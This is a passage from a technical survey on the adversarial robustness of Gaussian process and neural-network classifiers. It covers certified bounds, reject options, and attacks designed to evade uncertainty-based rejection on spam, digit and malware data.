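That test covered changes to at most ten pixels, which a standard image-processing method chose as the most distinctive. The guarantee assumes that the attacker leaves all other pixels unchanged. The data sets were also small. The extended version, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, reports using 1,000 training points for each of the two-class image tasks and 11 of the 57 features for spam. Accuracy was about 98% on the 3s and 8s, 93% on spam and 90% on pictures of T-shirts and shirts.

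#### What an attack can miss

The bounds can also expose weak attacks, whose failure can make an unsafe input look safe. On a two-feature task, a one-step gradient attack never changed the label of one test input, however large the permitted change, because the gradient there pointed away from the boundary, as it does at −0.5 in the two-point example. Branch and bound proved that inputs with the other label existed within reach. On two images of digits, the gradient attack failed even when the selected pixels could take any value, but branch and bound again found changes that worked.

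### Does a better approximation make the classifier more robust?

Blaas and colleagues used their bounds to compare two ways of training the same model, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. For 50 test inputs per data set, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest class probability in a fixed region. A smaller difference counts as greater robustness. Expectation propagation gave smaller differences on all three data sets, by a factor of about five on the two-feature data and the digits but only slightly on spam.

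They then checked how close each approximation came to the true distribution of the hidden function. For comparison, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the true distribution if it runs long enough.

| Data set | Distance, Laplace | Distance, expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

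The more accurate approximation was more robust on all three data sets, and the difference in robustness was smallest on spam, where the two approximations were nearly equally accurate. But three data sets are few, and the differences in accuracy and robustness were not closely proportional. Expectation propagation was seven times closer to the standard on the two-feature data and only 1.6 times closer on the digits, yet the gain in robustness was about the same on both.

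The measure is also flawed because a classifier whose probabilities all lie near one half has a small difference everywhere, even if its boundary runs right past the test input. Flattening the output can leave the boundary exactly where it was, as in the example with added noise. So these results show that better approximation goes with steadier probabilities on these tasks, but not that an attacker has to move the input further.

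More training data had a mixed effect on robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* compares three sparse inducing-point approximations on 250 to 7,500 training images. For two of them, robustness generally rose with more images, though one of the two became numerically unstable beyond 2,500. The third became slightly less robust on digits and stayed level on clothing. Increasing the number of inducing points from 100 to 500 made little difference, whereas increasing it from four to six on Smith and colleagues' credit data eliminated the guarantee. This difference probably comes partly from how the guarantees are calculated. Smith and colleagues add up worst cases across the whole domain, while branch and bound keeps splitting a small region until the excess in the bound is gone.

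### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The certificates above concern the classifier's answer after averaging over its uncertainty about the hidden function. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) studied the hidden function itself. They asked how likely a function drawn at random from the trained Gaussian process is to stay within δ of its value at the test input throughout the surrounding region.

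The main tool is the Borell–TIS inequality, which applies to the maximum of a mean-zero random Gaussian function over a region. The chance that this maximum exceeds its expected value by u or more is at most exp(−u²/(2σ²)), where σ² is the function's largest variance in the region. For example, if the expected maximum is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the chance that the function reaches 0.5 somewhere in the region is at most exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

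Cardelli and colleagues applied this method to a regression problem and to handwritten digits, where they used the fact that very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes. The method does not carry over to Gaussian process classification because class probabilities are not Gaussian. This limitation was one reason for the later work on branch and bound. The two guarantees also measure different things, since a random function can have a high chance of changing somewhere in the region even when the average barely moves.

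*Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models (2024)* bounds the probability that an attack on a Gaussian process classifier succeeds. The bound depends on the size of the perturbation, the kernel and the distance between the closest two training points with different labels. That distance also limits the shared radius of the secure classifier, so a single pair of close points with different labels can weaken both guarantees. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression (2025)* still describes guarantees against adversarial perturbations as relatively underexplored for Gaussian processes.

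### A stable answer can be wrong

None of these calculations uses the labelling oracle. For the two +1 points at 0 and 2, branch and bound can prove that every input from 0.5 to 1.5 gets the label +1. If the true class is −1 between 0.9 and 1.1, as in the earlier example, the proof is still correct, but the classifier mislabels every input in that interval. The certified digit classifier that disagreed with people failed in the same way.

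The whole-domain bound has a similar gap. Even if at least three features must change to turn a confident "spam" into a confident "not spam", a spammer can still look for a message that the filter already confidently labels "not spam". The bound offers no protection against such a message because the spammer doesn't need to change it.

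## What a reject option adds and what it costs

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but a stable answer is still a guess where there are no training data. A classifier that must label every input has to guess there. For example, either class fits the data at the midpoint between the +1 points at 0 and 2, so a guarantee there can only come from an assumption. A classifier with a reject option can decline to label the midpoint.

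*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that in the extreme case where all the training data lie at a single point, no classifier can guarantee few errors on arbitrary test inputs unless it may reject some of them. It also shows that a classifier can sometimes reject few inputs when the user knows something about the true classes. Suppose the +1 class is a single interval on a line, with +1 examples at 3 and 5 and −1 examples at 1 and 8. The interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 5 and 8. A classifier that rejects inputs in those two gaps and classifies all others never makes a mistake, whatever inputs an attacker chooses.

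### Near a boundary or far from the data

The standard rule for rejection goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, on character recognition, and in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that an input belongs to class +1, answering +1 costs 1 − p on average and answering −1 costs p. Rejection is the cheapest choice when both of these exceed c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes in this form:

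- answer +1 if p > 1 − c
- answer −1 if p < c
- otherwise reject

With c = 0.2, the classifier rejects inputs for which p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above one half, it never rejects, because guessing the more likely class always has a lower expected loss than rejecting.

No rule has a lower average cost if p is the true probability, but real classifiers only estimate p. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An attacker makes this problem worse by looking for inputs where the estimate is wrong, so a low average cost on ordinary data doesn't protect against such inputs.

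*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the classes overlap, usually near the decision boundary, and novelty rejection where there were few or no training data. Chow's rule, which compares an estimate of p with a threshold, suits ambiguity rejection. The comparison means little far from the data, where there is no evidence about p. The secure classifier's distance threshold is a form of novelty rejection.

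Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also describe a reject option that distinguishes ambiguous inputs from novel ones. It uses conformal prediction, which assigns each possible label to the new input in turn and measures how unusual the labelled input would be among the earlier examples. The method keeps every label for which the labelled input is not too unusual. If it keeps both labels, the input is ambiguous, and if it keeps neither, the input is novel. The classifier outputs a label only when exactly one remains.

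The user chooses the probability ε that the true label is not among those kept. An input counts as an error if it keeps neither label, but never if it keeps both. The error rate among the answers, meaning inputs that keep exactly one label, is therefore (ε minus the share of inputs with no label) divided by the share with exactly one. If ε is 5%, 1% of inputs have no label and 80% have exactly one, then 5% of the answers are wrong. If only 40% have exactly one, the error rate rises to 10%. The guarantee requires every ordering of the examples to be equally likely. An attacker who alters the test inputs violates this condition, so the guarantee does not cover evasion.

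### An attacker with unlimited reach

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker against whom rejection is essential. The classifier works on features that a neural network computes from the input. Because a tiny change to an image can move its features a long way, the attacker may move the features any distance, but only within a random subspace, such as in either direction along one random line. The attacker knows the classifier, the subspace and the true class. The true class stays the same however far the features move, because the move is assumed to come from an imperceptible change to the image.

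Against this attacker, any classifier that always answers leaves at least one class exposed. For any small δ, there is a class for which at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs are vulnerable in this sense: a random direction leads to a wrong answer with probability at least ½ − δ. The proof compares volumes:

1. Draw a ball around the origin that is so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre.
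2. The classifier divides the whole ball among two or more classes, so at least one class gets no more than half the volume.
3. Take an input of that class and shift the ball so that the input is at its centre. The shift is tiny compared with the ball, so the classifier still gives another class to at least ½ − δ of the volume.
4. Picking a random point in the ball amounts to picking a random direction and then a distance. At least ½ − δ of the directions must therefore contain a point with a wrong label.

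Bending the boundary to protect one class gives that class more of the ball and leaves less for the others. However, the proof relies on very large distances. With 512 features and δ = 0.01, the ball's radius is about 2,260 times the radius that contains 99% of each class.

A thresholded nearest-neighbour rule, which is the secure classifier's rule applied to features, can resist the same attacker. Balcan and colleagues call its radius τ. The attacker wins only if the random line passes within τ of a training point of another class. Otherwise, the classifier rejects the input or classifies it correctly. If such a training point is 10τ away, a random line passes close enough to it 6.4% of the time with two features, 0.5% of the time with three, and about 3 times in 10 billion with ten.

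In general, let n be the number of features, k the dimension of the attacker's subspace, m the number of training points and r the distance from the input to the nearest training point of another class. If τ is small compared with r√(1 − k/n), the probability that the attacker wins is at most

m · (cτ / (r√(1 − k/n)))ⁿ⁻ᵏ + m · c₀ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where c is a positive constant and c₀ a constant between 0 and 1. The second term appears only in the appendix, although the proof needs it.

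For a single line, the chance of passing within τ of a point at distance r is roughly the ratio of the surface area of a sphere of radius τ to that of a sphere of radius r, which gives the power n − 1. For a larger subspace, Balcan and colleagues add one random direction at a time. Once the attacker has i directions, only the part of r perpendicular to all of them still separates the input from the training point, and this part is usually about r√(1 − i/n). The second term covers the rare cases when it is much shorter, and the factor m adds up the risk over all training points. Balcan and colleagues do not give values for c and c₀, so the bound shows how quickly the risk falls as features are added but not how large it is for a particular data set.

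They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and an attacker confined to one random line. In some runs they first deleted every training point that had a neighbour of another class within a distance σ. These are the results for features learned with labels:

| Classifier | Wrong on unaltered images | Wrong under attack | Unaltered images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, always answers | 5.6% | 100% | None |
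| τ = 3, no deletion | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| τ = 2, no deletion | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, σ = 2 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

An attacker who can move an input any distance can always defeat a linear classifier, because the classifier predicts one class far out in one direction and a different class far out in the other, and at least one of them is wrong. Balcan and colleagues point out that rejecting inputs near the linear boundary would not help, since the attacker can move past the rejected strip. Only novelty rejection works against such an attacker.

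Much of the improvement comes from deleting training points. With 512 features, a random line is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any given training point, so moving the input along the line barely brings it closer to that point. Most of the 33.4% of failures must therefore involve images that already had a training point of another class within about τ. The classes were not separated well enough for the theorem to apply to these images, and deletion removed many of those training points. The share of unaltered images rejected also depends on the features. For features learned without labels, τ = σ = 2 gave 3.1% errors under attack but rejected 49.9% of unaltered images.

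### Detecting attacks at twice the distance

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) concluded that a reject option helps only a little, which seems to contradict the previous conclusion. His attacker can move an input in any direction, but by no more than ε. He calls a classifier with a reject option a detector. A detector is robust on an input if it classifies the unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would be perfect.

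Tramèr proves that any such detector can serve to build a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input, and use its answer if it gives one.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that input's class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search always finds a point the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x itself and x is within the search radius. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and any answer the detector gives within that distance is right.

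Error-correcting codes rely on the same argument. If a receiver can detect any change of up to ten symbols in a message, no two valid messages differ in ten symbols or fewer. The receiver can therefore correct up to five changed symbols by choosing the nearest valid message.

In the two-point example, suppose that real data occur only at 0 and 2 and that the secure classifier's balls have a radius of 0.1. The classifier then rejects or correctly labels every input that an attacker has shifted by less than 1.9. Tramèr's theorem implies that some always-answering classifier withstands shifts of less than 0.95, and the plain nearest-neighbour rule, with its boundary at 1, does so. Finding the nearest accepted input is easy here because it always lies in the ball around the nearest training point. With a neural network, this search is a hard optimisation problem, so the resulting classifier is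 usually too slow to use.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If this detector accepts an input that an attacker has moved by ε, everything within ε/2 of that input has the same label. This includes the point halfway back to the original, which the classifier labels correctly, so the accepted input is labelled correctly too. Tramèr states this result for every measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. If distance is the number of changed bits, two inputs that differ in one bit have no point between them, and the result can fail.

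Doubling the distance is still a gain. In a digit image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey. A classifier that always answers must give this grey image one class, so it fails on every digit of the other nine classes, whereas a detector can reject the image.

#### Testing published claims

Tramèr used the equivalence to check 14 published detectors, comparing the robustness claimed for each at distance ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes with an L2 norm of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another supposedly worked on handwritten digits at an L2 distance of 8.9, more than the average distance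 from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

The claims could still be true, because a slow classifier might in principle be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr considers that unlikely, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. A simpler explanation is that most of the developers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

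Results for certified defences closely match the equivalence. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that limit, 8/255. For a classifier at 8/255 and a detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Why both results can be true

Tramèr's proof combines two moves, the attacker's move from x to the altered input and the search's move from there to an accepted input. The detector is robust only to moves the attacker could have made, so the combined move must be one of these. This holds when the only limit is on distance, but not when the attacker is confined to a random line. The search would then leave the line and might end at a training point of another class that the attacker could never have reached.

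If the defender knew the line, searching along it would usually recover the right class. But the defender can't determine the line from the altered input alone, and without a reject option has to guess the class.

Another difference is that Balcan and colleagues report rejections of unaltered images separately, whereas Tramèr counts them as errors. This matters less than the difference between the attackers. For τ = σ = 2 in the table, adding the two rates gives an error of at most 8.1% by Tramèr's count, compared with 100% for the linear classifier.

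The value of rejection therefore depends on what limits the attacker. If only distance is limited, rejection can at most double the distance that the classifier withstands. If the attacker can go any distance but only in a few random directions, rejection can almost completely protect a classifier that would otherwise be certain to fail. If neither distance nor direction is limited, rejection does not help, because the attacker can move the features right up to a training point of another class. Real attackers choose their directions carefully, so the random-direction model is more doubtful than the distance limit. Balcan and colleagues defend this model as a simplified picture of changes to properties such as brightness, contrast or rotation.

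### Deciding what to reject after seeing the attack

A rejection rule that never changes has another weakness. An attacker who finds a single accepted mistake can submit it repeatedly, and the error rate can then approach 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs, including the attacker's, before it decides what to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

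1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Look for another rule in the same family that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule remains.

In Gourdeau and colleagues' example, the first two bits are always equal in the training data. Suppose h uses the first bit. If the first two bits differ in many test inputs, Rejectron finds the rule that uses the second bit and rejects those inputs.

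The guarantee limits the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier rejects plus the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. With n training inputs and n test inputs, the bound is on the order of √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning without an attacker achieves d/n, or 0.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable when the test inputs can come from anywhere.

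Their main result also assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. For Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel, the guarantee is vacuous because they can fit any labels on any set of distinct training points, which makes the family's VC dimension infinite.

The method also needs test inputs in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, for example, that the operators of an image filter could run it once a day and inspect the rejected images. They warn against using the method when the training data underrepresent some groups of people, because rejections would then be spread unevenly across groups.

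Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the method performed poorly with deep networks under an attack designed for learners that adapt to the test inputs. They combined this kind of adaptation with a version of Tramèr's rule, which rejects inputs near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they reached 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. The gain is modest for a method that can both adapt to the test inputs and reject some of them, and the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison did slightly better at the same radius.

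### The price on ordinary inputs

When a classifier rejects an unaltered input, the user gets no classification. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, define two error rates to describe the trade-off. The nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. They prove that enlarging the rejected region while keeping the decision boundary fixed always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error.

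One of their examples has two equally common classes on a line, with densities 1.5e^(−1.5x) and 0.5e^(−0.5x). The attacker changes the rates from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.7, which makes the classes more alike. With the boundary at about 1.1, where the original densities are equal, the nominal error is 31% and the adversarial error is 40%. Rejecting everything between 0.8 and 1.4 raises the nominal error to 40% and lowers the adversarial error to 31%.

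The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since rejection counts as an error in one rate and not in the other. It assumes that both ordinary and altered inputs occur in the newly rejected region. If ordinary inputs never occur there, rejecting the region adds no errors on ordinary inputs, which is the ideal case for novelty rejection. Near a decision boundary the trade-off is much harder to avoid, because ordinary inputs often occur there. The theorem does not settle whether moving the boundary and the rejected region together could reduce both error rates.

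A user must still decide how many rejections one avoided error is worth. Balcan and colleagues choose τ to minimise the error under attack plus c times the share of ordinary inputs rejected, which is Chow's trade-off with an attacker added. They suggest c = ½ for someone who would accept one more percentage point of rejections to reduce errors by two points, but that exchange rate corresponds to c = 2.

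### Forcing a classifier to reject

An attacker may only want an input to be rejected, even though a rejection does not count as an evasion. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found that some defences make such rejections very easy to cause. One of them, CCAT, rejects inputs on which the network has low confidence. On handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and had 75.5% robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made it reject the image.

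Tramèr's measure cannot reveal this problem because it treats the rejection of any altered input as a success. Chen and colleagues instead charge for rejections according to the size d of the change, where ε is the largest change allowed. They use two kinds of rejection loss:

- The step loss is 1 if d is at most a chosen fraction of ε, and 0 otherwise.
- The ramp loss is (1 − d/ε)ᵗ. For a change half as large as ε, this is 0.25 with t = 2 and 0.06 with t = 4.

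A wrong answer always has a loss of 1. For each input, the attacker picks the change that maximizes the classifier's loss, and the total robust loss is the average of these maximum losses.

Penalizing rejections of small shifts also reduces what rejection can achieve. Suppose a classifier has its boundary at 1, an input is at 0, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1.33. Without rejection, the attack succeeds. If the classifier rejects everything between 0.67 and 1.33, the attacker can no longer cause an error, and the classifier still classifies the input correctly after shifts of less than 0.67. The input withstands shifts of up to 1.33 times its distance from the boundary, and the attacker needs at least half of that maximum shift to force a rejection.

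Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes, in which rejecting any change of up to αε counts as an error. By their bound, adding the best choice of rejected strip to a classifier robust at distance (1 + α)ε/2 is enough to withstand attacks of size ε. For α = 0, this is Tramèr's factor of two. For α = ½, the attack can be only a third larger than the distance at which the original classifier is robust, and for α = 1 rejection adds nothing.

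#### Rejecting inconsistent predictions

Chen and colleagues' own defence, CPR, implements the rejected strip. It takes an adversarially trained network and uses projected gradient descent to search for a nearby input that the network labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original input. Chen and colleagues set the search distance so that CPR rejected about 1% of correctly classified digits and 5% of correctly classified photographs. They compared it with networks that reject by confidence, including two trained by standard adversarial methods, AT and TRADES. The table gives the total robust loss when rejecting an input changed by up to 5% of ε counts as an error.

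| Method | Digits, ε = 0.3 | Digits, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, rejects by confidence | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, rejects by confidence | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.926 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AT with CPR | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

The networks were trained against attacks of the smaller size in each pair. CPR had the best result in every column, and its lead was by far the largest on digits under the larger attack. On CIFAR-10 its lead was smaller, and an attacker can still cause a bad outcome on about 43% of images at the usual radius.

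An attacker can still force CPR to reject an input by making larger changes. When Chen and colleagues counted every rejection within 0.3 per pixel as an error, the TRADES version of CPR withstood their strongest attack on only 0.4% of digits. This is why CPR did worse than confidence-based rejection on digits under the ramp loss with t = 2. Its loss was about 0.13, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with confidence-based rejection. CPR also slows each prediction because it takes 10 or 20 gradient steps.

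The results of these tests depend on the attack used. By Tramèr's measure, the TRADES version of CPR had 61.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. An attack designed to find wrong answers that CPR would accept reduced this to 57.2%.

#### Robust accuracy and reliable rejection

Better accuracy under attack does not guarantee better rejection. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared rejection under six adversarial training methods by ranking each network's answers by its uncertainty. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the network accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible rejection rate. On CIFAR-10, a recent method called IKL-AT had an average accuracy of 69.9% over unaltered and attacked images, compared with 68.1% for ordinary adversarial training, but its AUGRC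 was slightly worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85.

At a practical threshold, where at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong, three of the strongest existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images in one of the training set-ups.

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training to improve both measures. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. The proportions give the class probabilities, and the total indicates the network's confidence. During training, an attack searches for the small input change that most distorts this evidence, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable. The network still rejects inputs based on the uncertainty of its class probabilities.

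Averaged over four ways of augmenting the training images, the method raised accuracy across unaltered and attacked images to 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best existing method, and lowered AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52. Rejection can improve without higher accuracy under attack. With basic augmentation, the new method was slightly less accurate under attack than IKL-AT (55.4% compared with 56.2%) but had a better AUGRC on attacked images (10.70 compared with 11.27). Even a perfect ranking would give IKL-AT an AUGRC of about 9.6, because ranking cannot remove the errors that remain when the network accepts every image.

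These results probably make all the methods look better than they are, because Sournac and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack and projected gradient descent, neither of which is designed specifically to get a wrong answer past the rejection threshold. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an attack designed to do this did more damage than AutoAttack. AUGRC also adds no extra penalty when a tiny change to an image causes it to be rejected, so a method can score well even if an attacker can force rejections.

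## Whether the model's own uncertainty can decide what to reject

A neural network usually needs extra training or repeated sampling to give a useful estimate of its uncertainty. A Gaussian process classifier gives a mean and a variance with every prediction, so a user can reject inputs for which the mean is close to zero or the variance is high. This rejection rule catches many attacks that are not designed to avoid it, but an attacker who takes both quantities into account can usually get past it.

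### When each signal fires

The mean and the variance respond to different things, as four small cases with l = 1 and no noise show.

| Input | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between +1 at 0 and −1 at 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Midway between +1 at 0 and +1 at 2 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Midway between +1 at 0 and −1 at 0.5 | 0 | 0.002 |
| At 5, with +1 at 0 and −1 at 2 | −0.013 | 0.9999 |

The mean is close to zero both when nearby training points have conflicting labels and when there are no training points nearby, so the mean alone is not enough to tell an ambiguous input from a novel one. The variance is high far from the training data, but it does not depend on the labels, so it does not show whether nearby labels conflict. In the third row, the variance is almost zero even though the two neighbours have opposite labels, so a rule based on variance alone would accept this input, and the predicted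 label would be a guess.

With one training point, the variance at an input of similarity k is 1 − k², so rejecting every input with variance above 0.51 is the same as requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. More training points can only lower the variance, so the same threshold then accepts everything inside the secure classifier's balls and usually some inputs outside them, which the safety proof does not cover. One such input is the midpoint in the first two rows, whose similarity to either training point is only 0.61.

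### Thresholds against attacks that ignore them

*How Wrong Am I?* hypothesised that attacked inputs lie further from the training data than ordinary ones and so have a higher variance. To test this as a defence, the researchers found the ranges that contained 95% of the variances and 95% of the means on unaltered test data, and rejected inputs outside these ranges. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected. The saliency and one-step attacks were computed on the Gaussian process classifier itself, and the L2 attack was computed on the neural network that imitates a related Gaussian process model.

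| Task | Unaltered | Saliency | One step, ε = 0.1 | One step, ε = 0.2 | One step, ε = 0.4 | Optimised L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 96.6 | 44.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Digits, 1 or 9 | 8.9 | 29.8 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PDF malware | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

The rule worked well on spam, except against the L2 attack. On the 1-or-9 task, it rejected every digit altered by the largest step and about 30% of those altered by the saliency attack or by a step of 0.2. In every other case in the table, it rejected attacked inputs about as often as ordinary ones or less often. These percentages include altered inputs that the classifier still labelled correctly, which were the great majority on the malware task, so a low rejection rate does not always mean that attacks succeeded. But the classifier misclassified 38% of the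 spam messages altered by the L2 attack, 43% of the altered 1s and 9s and 47% of the altered 3s and 8s, and the rule rejected none of them.

Some of these failures probably come from how the rule treats the mean. On the 1-or-9 task, the L2 attack reduced the average size of the mean from 3.49 to 0.18, which should have been a clear warning. But if the 95% range covers the signed mean, it runs from the typical value for one class to the typical value for the other, with zero in the middle, so the rule would accept the inputs about which the classifier is least sure. The malware results fit this explanation. A one-step attack with ε = 0.4 reduced the average size of the mean from 0.31 to about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, and the rule rejected no inputs.

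The 3-or-8 task had a different problem. On unaltered digits, the absolute value of the mean averaged only about 10⁻⁸, which is what an RBF similarity falls to at a distance of six lengthscales. The classifier was still 94.4% accurate because only the sign of the mean decides the class. But its uncertainty on unaltered digits was already almost at its maximum, so an attack could hardly raise it further.

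Grosse and colleagues extended these experiments in their 2018 study and set the thresholds differently. They ranked the means and variances on held-out data, and rejected any input whose mean or variance was above the fourth-highest value or below the fourth-lowest. They counted rejecting an attacked input as a success and rejecting an ordinary one as an error. With this scoring, accuracy under attack was generally above 90%, and above 97% on the 3-or-8 task. The main exceptions were some one-step attacks on spam, where it was around 36%, and the L2 attack on the 1-or-9 task.

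Grosse and colleagues also compared inputs that the classifier got right with those it got wrong. With few exceptions, the variance was similar for both. It rose with the size of the change to the input, whether or not the change had caused an error. The L2 attack even lowered the variance on every task. They suggest that this is because the attack minimises the same distance that the RBF kernel uses, or because the L2 norm is easier to optimise and so gives stealthier attacks.

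### An attack on the uncertainty itself

None of these attackers was trying to avoid rejection. Grosse and colleagues therefore designed an attack that includes both signals in the optimisation, and called the results high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples:

minimise |δ|₂

subject to P(wrong class at x + δ) > 0.95

and variance(x + δ) ≤ variance(x)

An altered input that meets these conditions passes any rule that rejects inputs only for low confidence or high variance, provided the original input would have passed and the rule's confidence threshold is at most 0.95. In the version of the study that includes malware, the attack succeeded on every input for the spam, malware and 1-or-9 tasks, and on 93% of inputs for the 3-or-8 task. In the version with pictures of clothing, every attack produced the wrong class.

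Keeping the variance low usually required very little extra change to the input. When Grosse and colleagues dropped that condition, the average size of the change stayed almost the same on every task except 3-or-8. The two-point example suggests why. An input at 0.5 has a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.18. To reach an equally confident wrong answer, the attacker has to move it to 1.5, where the mean is −0.65 and the variance is again 0.18. Moving towards the other class's training points both raises confidence in the wrong class and lowers the variance. With many features, the attacker can reach a confident error in other ways, and without the condition the variance often did rise.

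The reported sizes of the changes are hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues give average L2 changes of 0.64 for spam, 23.4 for 3-or-8, 39.5 for malware and 47.4 for 1-or-9. But the L2 distance between two images of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 is at most 28, so 47.4 is impossible unless the attack left the permitted range. Their printed formula for the L2 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features. If they used that formula, 47.4 corresponds to an average change of 0.06 per pixel and 23.4 to 0.03, which would be small. They judged by eye that the altered digits still resembled the original class, but they did not ask people to label them.

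Another weakness of the malware result is that this attack treats the features as continuous numbers, when most of them are binary and record whether something is present in a file. No real file has a feature that is 3% present, so the success rate is weak evidence about whether an attacker could build a working malicious file this way.

#### Transfer to Bayesian neural networks

Models that were not used to create the altered inputs also misclassified most of them. Bayesian neural networks were 91.6% to 98.8% accurate on unaltered spam and digits, and 99.2% accurate on unaltered malware. On the altered inputs, their accuracy fell to about 5% for malware and the 1-or-9 task, 10% for spam and 20% for the 3-or-8 task.

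The Bayesian networks made many of their errors with high confidence. They also gave low confidence to some altered inputs that they classified correctly, so a confidence threshold would have accepted wrong answers and rejected some right ones. An attacker who knows only that the defender uses some kind of Bayesian uncertainty could therefore build the attack on a Gaussian process and have a good chance of getting past the threshold.

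Attacks built on ordinary neural networks did not transfer in the same way. When Grosse and colleagues raised κ, the setting that pushes Carlini and Wagner's attack further past the boundary, from below 1 to 80, the Gaussian process classifier did not become consistently more confident in its errors. Its average mean stayed close to the level for ordinary inputs that it misclassified. A network's high confidence is a poor guide to the Gaussian process's confidence, so thresholds on the Gaussian process still offer some protection against an attacker who does not know about them.

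The whole-domain bound of Smith and colleagues limits this kind of attack, but it gave no guarantee on the spam data, where the new attack succeeded every time.

### Rejecting only when the output is exactly zero

In the 2021 version of *Killing Four Birds*, Grosse and colleagues tested rejection on their pairs of classifiers with short and long lengthscales. Using the same transferred attacks as before, they counted how many altered inputs each classifier rejected or labelled correctly. Rejection made no difference with a long lengthscale. With a short one, it helped or had no effect, except in two cases, both on the Hidost malware data, where the classifier's default answer was the more common class. They concluded that "only classifiers with steep decision functions benefit from rejection".

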